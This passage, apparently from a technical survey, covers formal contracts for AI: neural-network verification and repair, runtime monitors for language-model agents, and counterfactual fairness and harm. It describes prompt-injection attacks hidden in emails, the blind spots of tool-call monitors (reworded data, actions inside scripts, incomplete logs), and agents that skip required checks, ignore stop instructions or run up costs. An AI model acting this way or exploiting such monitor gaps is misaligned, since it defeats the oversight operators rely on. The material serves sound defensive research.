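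These counts are probably too low, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They can check a counterexample by running the network on it. But when a tool claims that a contract holds, they give it full points unless another tool finds a counterexample, even if the claim is false.

The remedy is to make the verifier hand over its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. For the two-unit network, the verifier has to show that y cannot exceed 1.5. It splits at zero and lists the facts for each side. On the side where x is positive, they are

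- y = x, because only the first unit is on
- x ≤ 1, from the "require" line
- y ≥ 1.5, which would have to be true of a counterexample.

Together these imply 1.5 ≤ 1, which is impossible. The other side works the same way with −x in place of x. A checker only has to add up the inequalities, confirm that the result is a contradiction, and confirm that the two sides cover every case. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose where to split. Farkas's lemma guarantees that any set of linear inequalities with no solution can be combined into a contradiction like this.

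The checker could also have bugs. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker in a language that supports mathematical proofs about programs, and proved that it never accepts a false certificate. The competition does not yet require certificates, though its organisers name this as a long-term goal. One difficulty is the size of the certificates, because a proof with a million splits needs a certificate with about a million parts.

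### Training a network that can be verified

When a verifier fails to prove a contract, either the contract is false or the proof is too hard. A developer can address both problems with certified training, which computes a bound on the worst error anywhere in the ball around each training picture and adjusts the network to reduce that bound. This makes the network more robust and its bounds tighter.

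Simple bounds overestimate the output whenever two units cancel each other or cannot both be on, as they did for the two-unit network. Training with these bounds therefore penalises the network for outputs it could never produce, and steers it away from useful combinations of units. Newer methods reduce this effect by averaging the bound with the error on the worst picture that a quick search finds.

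Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained in this way. Standard accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved that no change within the ball alters the label.

| Pictures | Allowed change per colour value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
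|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps in 255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps in 255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps in 255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step in 255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

An ordinary network gets about 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures right, so protection against changes of 2 steps lowers accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and protection against 8 steps lowers it by almost 40. Few buyers would accept that loss to protect against changes a person can hardly see.

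The first two rows also show how the limits of verification can distort a comparison. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier timed out on 14.3% of its pictures after 1,000 seconds each. If all of those were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the normal network. These results therefore don't show which network is more robust. Across all six networks that Kaulen tested, the 2,994 attempts that timed out used almost 35 days of computing.

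Each proof covers the ball around one test picture, so the 66%, like any other test score, may not carry over to pictures from a different source. An operator can run the verifier on each new picture, if there is time. That would prove that small changes don't alter the label, but not that the label is right.

### Repairing a network

A developer who doesn't want to retrain can use model repair, which changes the existing model just enough to satisfy the contract. In 2016 Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues applied it to learned Markov chains. Suppose a car's learned lane-changing routine succeeds on each attempt with probability 0.6, and the contract requires at least a 95% probability of success within three attempts. The actual probability is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. The smallest repair raises the probability of success on each attempt from 0.6 to about 0.632.

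A repair like this makes sense only if the developer can make the car behave that way. If 0.6 is a measurement of how often other drivers leave a gap, replacing it with 0.632 makes the model meet the contract without changing how often they do. Ghosh and colleagues also considered repairing the data by finding a small change to the training examples that makes the retrained model meet the contract.

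Neural networks are harder to repair because changing one weight can switch later units on or off, with effects that are difficult to predict. In 2021 Sotoudeh and Thakur avoided this problem by keeping two copies of the weights, the original to determine which units are on and a repaired copy to determine the values those units pass on. If the repair changes only one layer, the output for any given input changes in proportion to the changes in the weights. A standard optimisation program can then find the smallest change to that layer that satisfies the contract, or show that none exists.

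To see how this works for a whole range of inputs, suppose the contract for the two-unit network becomes stricter, so that y may be at most 0.8 for x between −1 and 1. Give the units adjustable weights a and b:

y = a × ReLU(x) + b × ReLU(−x).

On each side of zero, y follows a straight line, so its largest value there is at one end. The repair program only has to check x = −1, 0 and 1, which gives the conditions b ≤ 0.8 and a ≤ 0.8. Since both weights start at 1, the smallest repair sets both to 0.8.

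The repaired network provably meets the contract, but the repair also changed outputs that were already allowed. At x = 0.5, for example, the output went from 0.5 to 0.4. Only a fifth of the inputs violated the contract, yet the repair changed the output for every input except zero. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy on other inputs "drawdown". The proof does not cover drawdown, or how far the repair carries over to similar faulty inputs that were not on the list. Researchers measure both on a test set.

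In 2022, Fu and Li proposed a more local repair, which adds a patch that is active only near the faulty inputs. In the example, a new unit could subtract ReLU(y − 0.8) from the old output, which caps the output at 0.8 and leaves every permitted value unchanged. The patch makes the network larger, and a large network can have an enormous number of straight pieces to check or patch, which is also why verification is slow.

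Later methods work on bigger models because they guarantee less. In 2024 Nawas, Tao and Thakur repaired vision transformers so that they were guaranteed to label thousands of listed pictures correctly, and found that changing only the last layer kept the drawdown, the loss of accuracy on other pictures, very low. The guarantee covers only the listed pictures, so a model repaired on a thousand mislabelled stop signs could still mislabel another.

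None of these methods can yet give a large language model a contract covering everything it might write. Zheng and colleagues recommend leaving such models unproved and focusing proofs on the smaller programs around them, whose correct behaviour engineers can specify and check.

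## Contracts enforced while a language-model agent runs

A runtime monitor is a program that can sit between a language model and the outside world, where it checks each request the model makes and blocks any that would break a contract. It is most useful for agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, such as functions that search a database, send an email or pay a refund. Engineers tried runtime monitors on robots and control systems before language-model agents existed, and those older monitors could guarantee more because they looked ahead.

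### Safe policies and shields

In reachability analysis, the system must always keep a safe way back. Suppose a cleaning robot must never run out of charge away from its charger, and each metre uses 1 unit of charge on tiles or 2 on carpet. The safe policy is to drive straight back, which uses at most 2d units from d metres away. At 5 metres, the robot may move one metre in any direction if it has at least 14 units, because it could need 2 for that metre and 12 to return. With less charge, it may not move further from the charger.

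A shield enforces a rule like this on a system that is still learning. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields in 2018, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes how they work. An engineer writes the requirement in temporal logic, and a program turns it into a shield that intercepts unsafe actions before the learner carries them out. In the example, the learner can try any route, but the shield replaces "go on" with "turn back" when the charge is too low.

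Both methods depend on the figure of 2 units per metre. This figure is part of a model of the environment, which describes what can happen after each action. If somebody lays a thick rug on which the robot uses 3 units per metre, the robot can stop short of its charger even though the shield works as designed.

Bhardwaj considers shields infeasible for language-model agents in open-ended settings because nobody can list everything that a customer might write back or a web page might contain. The usual substitute is a monitor that checks only what has already happened and the action the agent proposes. It blocks the action if adding it to the record would break the contract. Because the monitor doesn't predict what will happen next, it can't steer the agent away from problems that start several steps later.

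### From a tool call to a verdict

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present a monitor of this kind called ContrAgent. Their contracts have the same assume-guarantee form as the ones for cameras and brakes, but they describe tool calls. Their running example, for an agent that handles refunds, looks like this in the format used earlier:

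```
refund agent
require   nothing
ensure    the agent obtains an approval at some point
          it pays no refund before the approval
          it pays no refund of more than $42
```

ContrAgent handles each proposed call in four steps.

1. It adds the call to the trace as one entry, with the name of the tool and its arguments. If the tool runs, its reply later goes into the same entry.
2. It evaluates a fixed set of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests. Some concern the call itself, such as "is this a refund?" and "is the amount at most 42?". Others use running totals, such as the number of transfers so far. All of them are ordinary code, so the same call after the same history always gets the same answers.
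3. It passes the answers to a finite automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The contract, written in temporal logic, determines the states and the moves between them. The refund contract needs three states: waiting for approval, approved, and broken.
4. If the call would put the automaton in the broken state, ContrAgent blocks it and removes it from the trace. Otherwise the tool runs.

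A run might go as follows.

| Proposed call | Verdict | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Pass | Waiting |
| Refund $30 | Block, no approval yet | Waiting |
| Obtain approval | Pass | Approved |
| Refund $50 | Block, over $42 | Approved |
| Refund $40 | Pass | Approved |

Xiao and colleagues discuss the case of the $50 refund. When ContrAgent blocks a call, the agent receives a message with the contract's name and instructions for what to do instead, so it can try again. An operator can also set ContrAgent to substitute a safer call or ask a person.

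In practice the program keeps only the part of the contract that still applies and updates it after each action, instead of building the whole automaton. Once the approval has come, for example, only "no refund of more than $42" remains. The computation needed for each check therefore doesn't grow with the length of the run.

The "require" line is empty here, but it could include a check that the approval service gives valid answers. Tests on tool results, user messages and permissions also belong there because the agent doesn't control them. A report can then use Meyer's rule to identify whether the agent or the service was at fault.

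The contract limits the size of each refund but not the number, so after one approval the agent could pay out $40 ten times. Limiting the number of refunds would fix this, and ContrAgent has a counter for it.

### Why "eventually" has to wait

The monitor can catch a refund without prior approval as soon as the agent proposes it, because nothing that happens later can make it acceptable. It can't flag a missing approval this way, because the agent might still get one at the next step. Similarly, if a rule requires every refund to eventually lead to a confirmation email, the agent could still send the email at any point during the run. The monitor can therefore judge that rule only when the run ends, after the customer has received the money. ContrAgent reminds the agent of its unmet obligations at the end of the session and marks the contract as failed if the agent still doesn't meet them.

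Requiring an approval "at some point" also fails sessions that need none, such as one where a customer only asks about opening hours. Elsewhere in the paper, Xiao and colleagues use a better form of the requirement, which is met if the check comes before the first refund or if the agent never pays one.

An engineer can make an obligation enforceable during the run by giving it a deadline. If the action right after a refund must be the confirmation email, the monitor can block anything else. However, deadlines can leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose a second contract forbids all emails to customers. ContrAgent checks for conflicts in advance by testing whether any run could satisfy every contract at once. A run without refunds could, so the test finds no conflict. Because ContrAgent checks each contract separately during the session, it allows the refund. It then blocks the email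 under one contract and every other action under the other. A shield that checked one step ahead would have blocked the refund.

### Tests on customer-service agents

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark in which an agent must follow written procedures in seven settings, including a bank, a hotel and a library. The procedures allow some tasks and forbid others. Success is the share of allowed tasks that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that end without the forbidden action. The researchers ran 40 tasks per setting with one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

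| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

Prompting and the judge made the agent safer mainly by making it refuse too much. The problem grew with the length of the procedure. The prompted agent completed 87% of the allowed tasks with one or two rules but only 18% with ten or more. With a weaker model, the prompted agent's safety rate fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98% because the model has no part in its verdicts. ContrAgent's success rate still fell to 68%, since a monitor can't make a weak agent more capable.

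SOPBench is a favourable test for contracts because it supplies its procedures as explicit trees of conditions, which leaves little to interpret. The same contracts did less well on recorded runs from 23 models, where they caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, they caught only 55% of 95 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover, since the predicates were almost always right. The contracts raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

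Two of the three researchers, Xiao and Liu, work at Sponsio Labs, which publishes the monitoring software they developed ContrAgent from. They therefore have a stake in these results, but their code is public and anyone can rerun the checks.

The contracts were also used to score finished runs on τ²-bench, which normally scores a customer-service agent only by the final state of a database. Across the benchmark's three settings, Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks. Requiring also that none of the four attempts broke a rule reduced the figure to 0% in every setting.

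That zero comes mostly from one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Claude broke it in 97% to 99% of the runs that the benchmark passed. Without this rule, the figures rise to 59%, 26% and 19%. Other violations matter more to a customer. In 46% of the telecom runs that passed, o4-mini acted before it had looked up the customer's data usage. The true rate of violations could be higher, because the contracts cover only 37 rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and order. They leave out any rule that depends on facts in the database.

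### What the monitor cannot see

A contract on tool calls cannot catch harm in the text an agent writes. AgentDojo, another benchmark, gives a partial measure of this limit. It hides an attacker's instructions in emails and other text that the agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection. The contracts block an action such as a payment if the recipient came from a tool's output, the user never mentioned it, and it isn't a legitimate target for the task. On recorded runs of 22 models, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no harmful tool call, but it might, for example, have repeated the attacker's message in its reply. In the others, the attacker got the agent to use a tool with values that were themselves legitimate.

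The 5.3% figure may be hard to match in practice, because the monitor took its list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. The monitor also compares values as text, so it can miss information the model has reworded.

A monitor also relies on the log, so its counts are wrong if the surrounding software fails to report a call. A test on a tool's result can run only after the tool has acted, so ContrAgent can keep a bad result from the agent but can't undo whatever the tool did to produce it.

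### Rules that come with the tools

A language model drafted ContrAgent's contracts, and people then reviewed them. That takes effort for every new set of tools, and many agents now use "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that other companies write. A skill usually comes with rules in plain English, which the agent is trusted to follow. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate these rules into a formal language. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then checks the trace against the rules.

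The main example is an agent that processes video from a car's dashboard camera. It estimates the camera's own motion, uses that estimate to identify moving objects, checks the format of the final result and delivers it. The rules require certain intermediate results, including the motion estimate, to be validated before another step uses them. The agent skipped this validation, so the final result depended on an unchecked estimate, even though every call looked normal and the result passed its format check.

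To catch a step that uses an unvalidated estimate, the monitor must identify when two calls refer to the same estimate. VIGIL's language has a variable for this, so a rule can require that no step use x unless an earlier step validated x. VIGIL also assumes that the trace is complete, so anything missing from it did not happen. Without this assumption, it could never detect that a validation was missing.

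Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule. It caught 69 of those (95.8%) and raised 8 false alarms, so 89.6% of its alarms were correct. AgentSpec, an earlier system that decides on one proposed action at a time, caught 47% of the violations, and a language model that read the whole recorded run caught 67%.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common violations are, and nearly half of these test runs contained one. VIGIL raised an alarm on 10% of the harmless runs. If only 1 run in 100 broke a rule, 1,000 runs would produce about 10 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so an operator who blocked the agent at every alarm would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

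The errors have clear causes. In one missed case, the agent ran a script that wrote an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. VIGIL missed this because both actions happened inside the script and neither appeared in the trace. In one false alarm, VIGIL flagged the move of a single meeting because a rule about bulk calendar changes had lost the word "bulk" in translation. The section after next covers such translation errors.

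In a separate study of 216 runs with published skills, VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and the researchers confirmed 34. In one, the instructions for a Databricks skill told the agent to stop if a command-line program was out of date. The version check didn't give the required result, but the agent carried on. In another, the agent broke no written rule because the contract was incomplete. It didn't limit how often the agent could resubmit a failed job, so the agent kept requesting expensive processors. NVIDIA, whose skills were involved, acknowledged that problem.

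### Budgets and missing evidence

A budget would have stopped the repeated jobs. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a similar case from late 2025, in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper's contract has seven parts: the inputs, the outputs, the tools the agent may use, its resource budgets, its time limit, the criteria for success, and the conditions that end the run. The budgets can cover tokens, calls, searches and money, and the contract ends when any budget runs out.

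An agent that delegates work has to take its helpers' budgets out of its own. If it has 100,000 tokens and gives two helpers 40,000 each, it has 20,000 left, and the helpers can't increase the total by delegating further. Ye and Tan report that in their tests, token use fell by 90% on tasks that the agent repeats and refines, and helpers never exceeded the parent agent's budget.

Budgets are easy to monitor because the monitor only has to count. They also help with contracts that require something to happen eventually. An agent that never stops never fails such a contract, but a time limit forces the run to end, and the monitor can then check whether the agent met the requirement. Ye and Tan note that token use is visible only after the fact, so a single long reply can exceed the budget before the monitor reacts. Their definitions are also inconsistent, because an agent that spends exactly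 its budget respects the constraint but still triggers the state "violated".

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a contract with five parts, meant for companies that have to maintain agents as models and rules change:

- the context, including who is asking and what evidence the agent needs
- the input
- a set of acceptable outcomes, since many different replies may be right
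- a procedure for reaching a verdict, which can be pass, fail or indeterminate
- an operating envelope, which limits time, cost and tool use and forbids certain actions.

The most useful idea in Song's contract is that an agent without the evidence it needs must decline to answer or pass the case to a person, and must name what is missing. Without this rule, an agent may conclude that a warehouse has no free space when the database query only timed out. An ordinary assume-guarantee contract would require nothing of the agent here, just as it required nothing of the camera in fog.

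Song acknowledges offering no proofs or benchmark. The contract lets a company release an agent if the agent follows the safety rules in all k trials, and the strength of this evidence depends on k. An agent that breaks a rule in 5% of runs would still pass ten independent trials about 60% of the time.

### The (p, δ, k) guarantee

The contracts of Xiao and colleagues show definitively whether each run complied, but they don't predict how often an agent will comply. Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts try to predict this. Each contract lists preconditions, invariants, rules on what the agent is authorised to do, and ways to recover from a violation. A single violation of a hard constraint breaks the contract, but the agent may briefly violate a soft constraint, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers.

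An agent satisfies a contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if two things are true of a session that starts with its preconditions met:

- with probability at least p, it never breaks a hard constraint
- with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints it keeps falls below 1 − δ, that share is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

With ten soft constraints, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent may break one constraint at any time, but if it breaks two or more, it has to return to at most one within three steps. An agent could still break all ten for three steps, behave well for one, and repeat the pattern throughout the session, which would satisfy the second condition even though the agent misbehaved three-quarters of the time.

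Bhardwaj also proves a bound on drift, the gradual departure of an agent from its intended behaviour. The drift score D runs from 0 to 1. By default, 60% of it measures broken constraints, and 40% measures how far the agent's recent mix of actions differs from a reference session. The theorem assumes that D changes according to

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW,

where α is the rate at which the agent drifts by itself, γ is the strength of the contract's correction, and the last term is random noise. In the long run, D then averages α/γ. For example, if drift adds 0.02 per step and the correction removes a tenth of the current score, the two balance at D = 0.2.

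The mathematics is standard, but the result depends on how well the equation describes real agents. The equation assumes that α and γ stay constant and that noise moves D in small steps, but a malicious instruction in an email can change an agent's behaviour all at once. Correction also varies by model, with recovery succeeding in 17% to 100% of cases. The equation lets D fall below zero, which the real score cannot do.

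Bhardwaj draws a design rule from the theorem: γ should exceed α, which keeps the average below 1. But D can't exceed 1 by definition, so this bound on the average rules out almost nothing. Only the value of α/γ is informative, and someone has to measure it. In a follow-up, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) acknowledge that none of their experiments estimated α, γ or σ.

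An agent can also make a serious mistake and still have a low average. Breaking one of 20 equally weighted constraints raises its score by 0.03, whether the constraint concerned its tone or a payment.

The evidence for the framework comes from a single-author preprint, which reports 1,980 sessions with seven models on the author's own 200-scenario benchmark. Agents with contracts met 88% to 100% of the hard constraints, and their drift stayed below 0.27. In the main comparison, they detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. The follow-up notes that an agent without a contract cannot report such violations, so it scores about zero by construction. The comparison shows that the monitor detects something, but not that it is better than another monitor.

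### When two agents fail together

For a chain of agents, Bhardwaj multiplied the probabilities that each agent and each handover works. This is valid only if failures are independent, an assumption the first paper stated but did not test. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it in August 2026 and found it badly wrong. They gave retail and financial tasks to two copies of Mistral Small, with the first passing its work to the second, and scored the results with ordinary code rather than a language model.

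Across 6,000 tasks, the first copy failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both copies would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. At least one copy failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 (90.0%) of those.

Suppose that each copy fails 10% of the time and the overlap is still 90%. If both fail with probability x, at least one fails with probability 0.2 − x. Then x = 0.9 × (0.2 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.095. The copies therefore fail together about 9.5% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. A company that uses the second copy as a backup, expecting to eliminate nine failures in ten, would eliminate about one in twenty.

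A chain that needs both copies to work succeeds 89% of the time, compared with 81% if failures were independent, because the copies tend to fail on the same tasks. Bhardwaj's original formula for chains therefore underestimates reliability when failures coincide. Applying the same multiplication to backups and reviewers is dangerous because it overestimates their reliability in that case.

Part of the 90% may come from the handover, since a bad result from the first copy makes the second one's task harder. But pairs of copies that never saw each other's output still overlapped by about 83%. Replacing the second copy with another model reduced the overlap to 74% for a model from the same company and 79% for one from a different company. The 74% figure is hard to interpret because that model was weaker and failed more often by itself, which lowers the overlap. Bhardwaj and colleagues found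 no consistent added benefit when the other model also came from a different company.

The overlap also depends on how often each agent fails, so the 90% figure may not apply to better models. In a further test with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, the second agent failed on all 33 tasks where Grok had failed, but the overlap was only 29% because the second agent also failed on 80 other tasks.

These results are a reason to use a monitor written in ordinary code rather than a second copy of the agent's model. The code can't understand free text, but it doesn't make a mistake just because the agent's model made it. Two monitors can still fail together if they read the same incomplete log.

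A developer can measure a whole system's reliability by running it and counting its successes. If that isn't possible, the developer can use a method from Bhardwaj and colleagues to calculate the lowest reliability consistent with how often smaller groups of agents succeed together. In a test with four copies of one model, all four succeeded on 53% of tasks. The lower bound calculated from single agents and pairs was only 25%, and adding data on groups of three raised it to 41%. Such figures apply only to the mix of tasks, arrangement of agents and model versions that were tested, so a developer has to measure again after every upgrade.

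## Counterfactual statements as terms of a contract

The monitors in the previous section check one trace at a time. For example, the log is enough to show whether a refund came after the approval. Other requirements compare what happened with what would have happened under different conditions. A lender may promise that an applicant would have received the same answer if she had belonged to another race. The log contains only the answer she did receive, so no single trace can show that the lender kept the promise. Computer scientists call requirements about several traces at once hyperproperties. If the developer can execute the counterfactual run, testing is straightforward. Otherwise somebody has to supply a causal model, which then becomes part of the contract's assumption.

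### Fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, made the lender's promise precise. Let A be the protected attribute, X everything else on record about a person, and Ŷ the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every person with X = x and A = a, every prediction y and every other value a′,

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a).

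The brackets stand for an intervention on A, which changes A and everything A influences. Both sides describe the same person, with the same background factors.

"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer. Suppose a driver's taste for red cars is X = U + A, where U is how aggressively she drives and A is 1 for one racial group and 0 for the other. Only aggressive driving causes accidents. A driver from the first group with U = 2 has X = 3. An insurer that sets prices by X alone bases her price on 3, but would have based it on 2 if she had belonged to the other group. An insurer that uses X − A bases her price on 2 in either case. In this example, the price is unfair unless the formula includes race.

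Kusner and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, that changing everybody's race would leave the average prediction unchanged. They rejected it because a company could meet it by favouring half the people and penalising the other half.

They tried the definition on the records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. One of their models treats all three scores as effects of a student's hidden "knowledge", together with race and sex, and predicts from the inferred knowledge alone. Its typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that only left out race and sex. Fairness therefore reduced accuracy slightly. The check that the ordinary models were unfair, however, assumed that the knowledge model was true, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't settle that.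 The contract is

```
predict (applicant)
require   the causal model of how race affects the records is right
ensure    the prediction would be the same if the applicant's race were different
```

Some people also object to intervening on the protected attribute itself. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) keeps that attribute fixed and uses hypothetical starting conditions instead. On the same law-school data, its criteria can lead to different conclusions about a model.

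### Harm

A contract can also require a system not to make anyone worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare each outcome with what a default action, such as no treatment, would have produced. If U(y) is how good outcome y is for the person, and ā is the default, the harm done by action a after outcome y is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y[ā] = y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y)),

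summed over the outcomes y\* that the default might have had. The maximum means that only cases where the person would have been better off count.

Suppose half of all patients die of a disease if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the rest.

| | Survive | Would have died untreated, but survive | Would have survived untreated, but die |
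|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

The last column is the expected harm if survival counts as 1 and death as 0. In both rows, benefit minus harm is 30%, the gain over no treatment, so a system that maximises survival ranks the two treatments equally. Richens and colleagues add a penalty of λ times the harm, and any positive λ makes Treatment 1 the better choice.

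They applied the penalty to a model, fitted to trial data, of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole. Near the most effective dose, small increases in the dose add a lot of harm and little benefit. A somewhat lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

A seemingly simpler rule, which gives a lower score to any death after Treatment 2, stops working if the world changes so that Treatment 2 becomes the harmless one. Richens and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, there is some shift after which maximising it leads to needless harm, even if the system retrains. The theorem doesn't give the probability of such a shift.

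The harm-based objective needs the causal model, which a trial can't supply. The two treatments have identical trial results, with 50% of patients surviving without treatment and 80% with it. Given only those figures, either treatment could be killing anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. A supplier with only a trial could therefore promise that expected harm is at most 20%, but not that it is zero.

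The contract also has to specify the default. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) discusses a philosophers' example in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Batman harmed Robin if the default was to give him the clubs, but only failed to benefit him if the default was to keep them. The paper defines harm relative to a default level of well-being, and accepts that reasonable people can disagree about that level. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful and is impractical for all but simple models.

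### Invariance to a named attribute

In 2021 Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues defined a stricter requirement for classifiers of text. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if some attribute Z, such as the genre of the film under review, had the value z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

Kusner and colleagues require two probability distributions to match for each person. This condition requires the output itself to match in every case.

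Nobody has both versions of a naturally written review, but the condition has consequences that a developer can check in ordinary data. These consequences depend on how the data were produced. If reviewers chose a star rating and then wrote the text, an invariant classifier's output must be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating. If readers assigned the rating after reading the text, and genre and rating are related only through a common cause, the output must be independent of genre overall. A developer who enforces the wrong form of independence may remove useful information without removing the dependence on genre. Passing the right check doesn't prove invariance, because changes in opposite directions can cancel, as they did for the robot's two controllers.

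### A temporal logic for "what if"

These three requirements concern single decisions. For systems that act over many steps, Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, added counterfactuals to temporal logic. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. To ask what would have happened in a particular run, they rewrite it as a structural causal model:

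next state = f(state, action, Uₜ), action = π(state).

Here Uₜ is the background factor at step t, and replacing the policy π with another is an intervention.

The logic PCFTL has an operator written I@t.P≥p(φ). It means that if intervention I had taken effect t steps before the end of the observed run, φ, evaluated from that step, would have held with probability at least p. When t = 0, the intervention changes nothing in the observed run, so the formula is an ordinary prediction about what will happen under I.

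Suppose the cleaning robot passes people in a corridor, with these chances for each person:

| Speed | Passes | Collides |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 40% |
| Slow | 90% | 10% |

In one run, at fast speed, it passed the first person and hit the second. The question is whether a slow policy would have avoided the collision with a probability of at least 70%. In the logic this is

slow@2 . P≥0.7 ( G[0,2] no collision ),

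where G[0,2] means "always, from now until two steps later".

The table doesn't determine f, so Kazemi and Paoletti use the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced for this purpose in 2019. For every possible next state i, the model draws a random number gᵢ from a fixed bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, and moves to the state with the largest

log pᵢ + gᵢ.

The shape of the curve guarantees that state i is chosen with probability exactly pᵢ. In the counterfactual, the probabilities change but the numbers gᵢ stay the same.

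Slowing down raises the score for "passes" and lowers the score for "collides". The slow robot therefore passes on every draw where the fast robot passes, so the first person is safe. At the second person, the fast robot collides on 40% of draws and the slow one on 10%, all of which are among the 40%. Given that the fast robot collided, the slow robot would have collided with probability 10/40 and avoided the collision with probability 75%, and the formula is true.

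A new run at slow speed would pass both people with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The counterfactual probability is lower, at 75%, because the collision is evidence of difficult conditions at the second person. The operator can also be applied to steps after the end of the observed run, using new random numbers for them. With three people instead of two, the probability is 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5%, and the formula becomes false.

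### Estimating the answer

For larger problems, a computer estimates the probability by sampling. At each observed step, it draws sets of Gumbel numbers and keeps only the sets that would have produced the recorded next state. It then reruns the process with the new policy and those sets, and counts how often φ holds.

Kazemi and Paoletti use a sequential test to decide how many runs are enough. To check whether the probability is at least 0.9, they compare two hypotheses, 0.92 and 0.88. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.88 by 0.88/0.92, and each failure multiplies them by 0.12/0.08. The test stops and answers "false" when the product of these factors reaches 16, or "true" when it falls to 0.21. Seven failures in a row are enough for "false", and 36 successes in a row for "true". These limits allow a 5% risk of wrongly answering "false" and a 20% risk of wrongly answering "true".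 For a safety contract, most buyers would want these two risks swapped.

In the first case study, a robot on a 4-by-4 grid had to reach a goal within ten steps and avoid an unsafe area, and its moves went wrong 10% of the time. The best policy would have done clearly better than a deliberately careless one, on average over the careless policy's recorded runs, but the improvement would have been smaller if it had taken over one step later. This result doesn't test the counterfactual part of the method, because counterfactual probabilities averaged over enough recorded runs equal the new policy's ordinary success rate, whichever valid causal model the developer assumes.

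The second case study used four tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small simulated worlds with doors, keys and objects. Neural networks trained for 10 million steps met the requirement of 90% success on all four tasks. The counterfactual policy, trained for only 200 steps, failed to meet it on any of them. Each verdict took at most 125 sampled runs. The method is evidently fast, but the policies differed so much that almost any method would have detected the difference.

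### When another model fits equally well

Suppose the slow robot is in danger only from trolleys that come up behind it, in conditions where the fast robot would have got away. The slow robot then collides only on draws where the fast robot passes. The fast robot passed the first person, which happens on 60 of every 100 draws, and the slow robot would have collided on 10 of those 60. It would have been safe at the second person. Its probability of avoiding any collision is therefore 50/60, or 83%, compared with 75% under the Gumbel-max model. As with the robot's two controllers, we can't distinguish the two models by experiment, but a contract with a threshold of 80% would hold under this model and fail under the Gumbel-max one.

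Oberst and Sontag preferred Gumbel-max because it is counterfactually stable, meaning that an intervention changes the outcome to another one only if it makes that other outcome relatively more likely. The trolley model breaks this rule, because a robot that passes the first person at fast speed might not have passed at slow speed, even though slowing down makes passing more likely. Stability is a reasonable default, but some real systems, such as trolleys, violate it.

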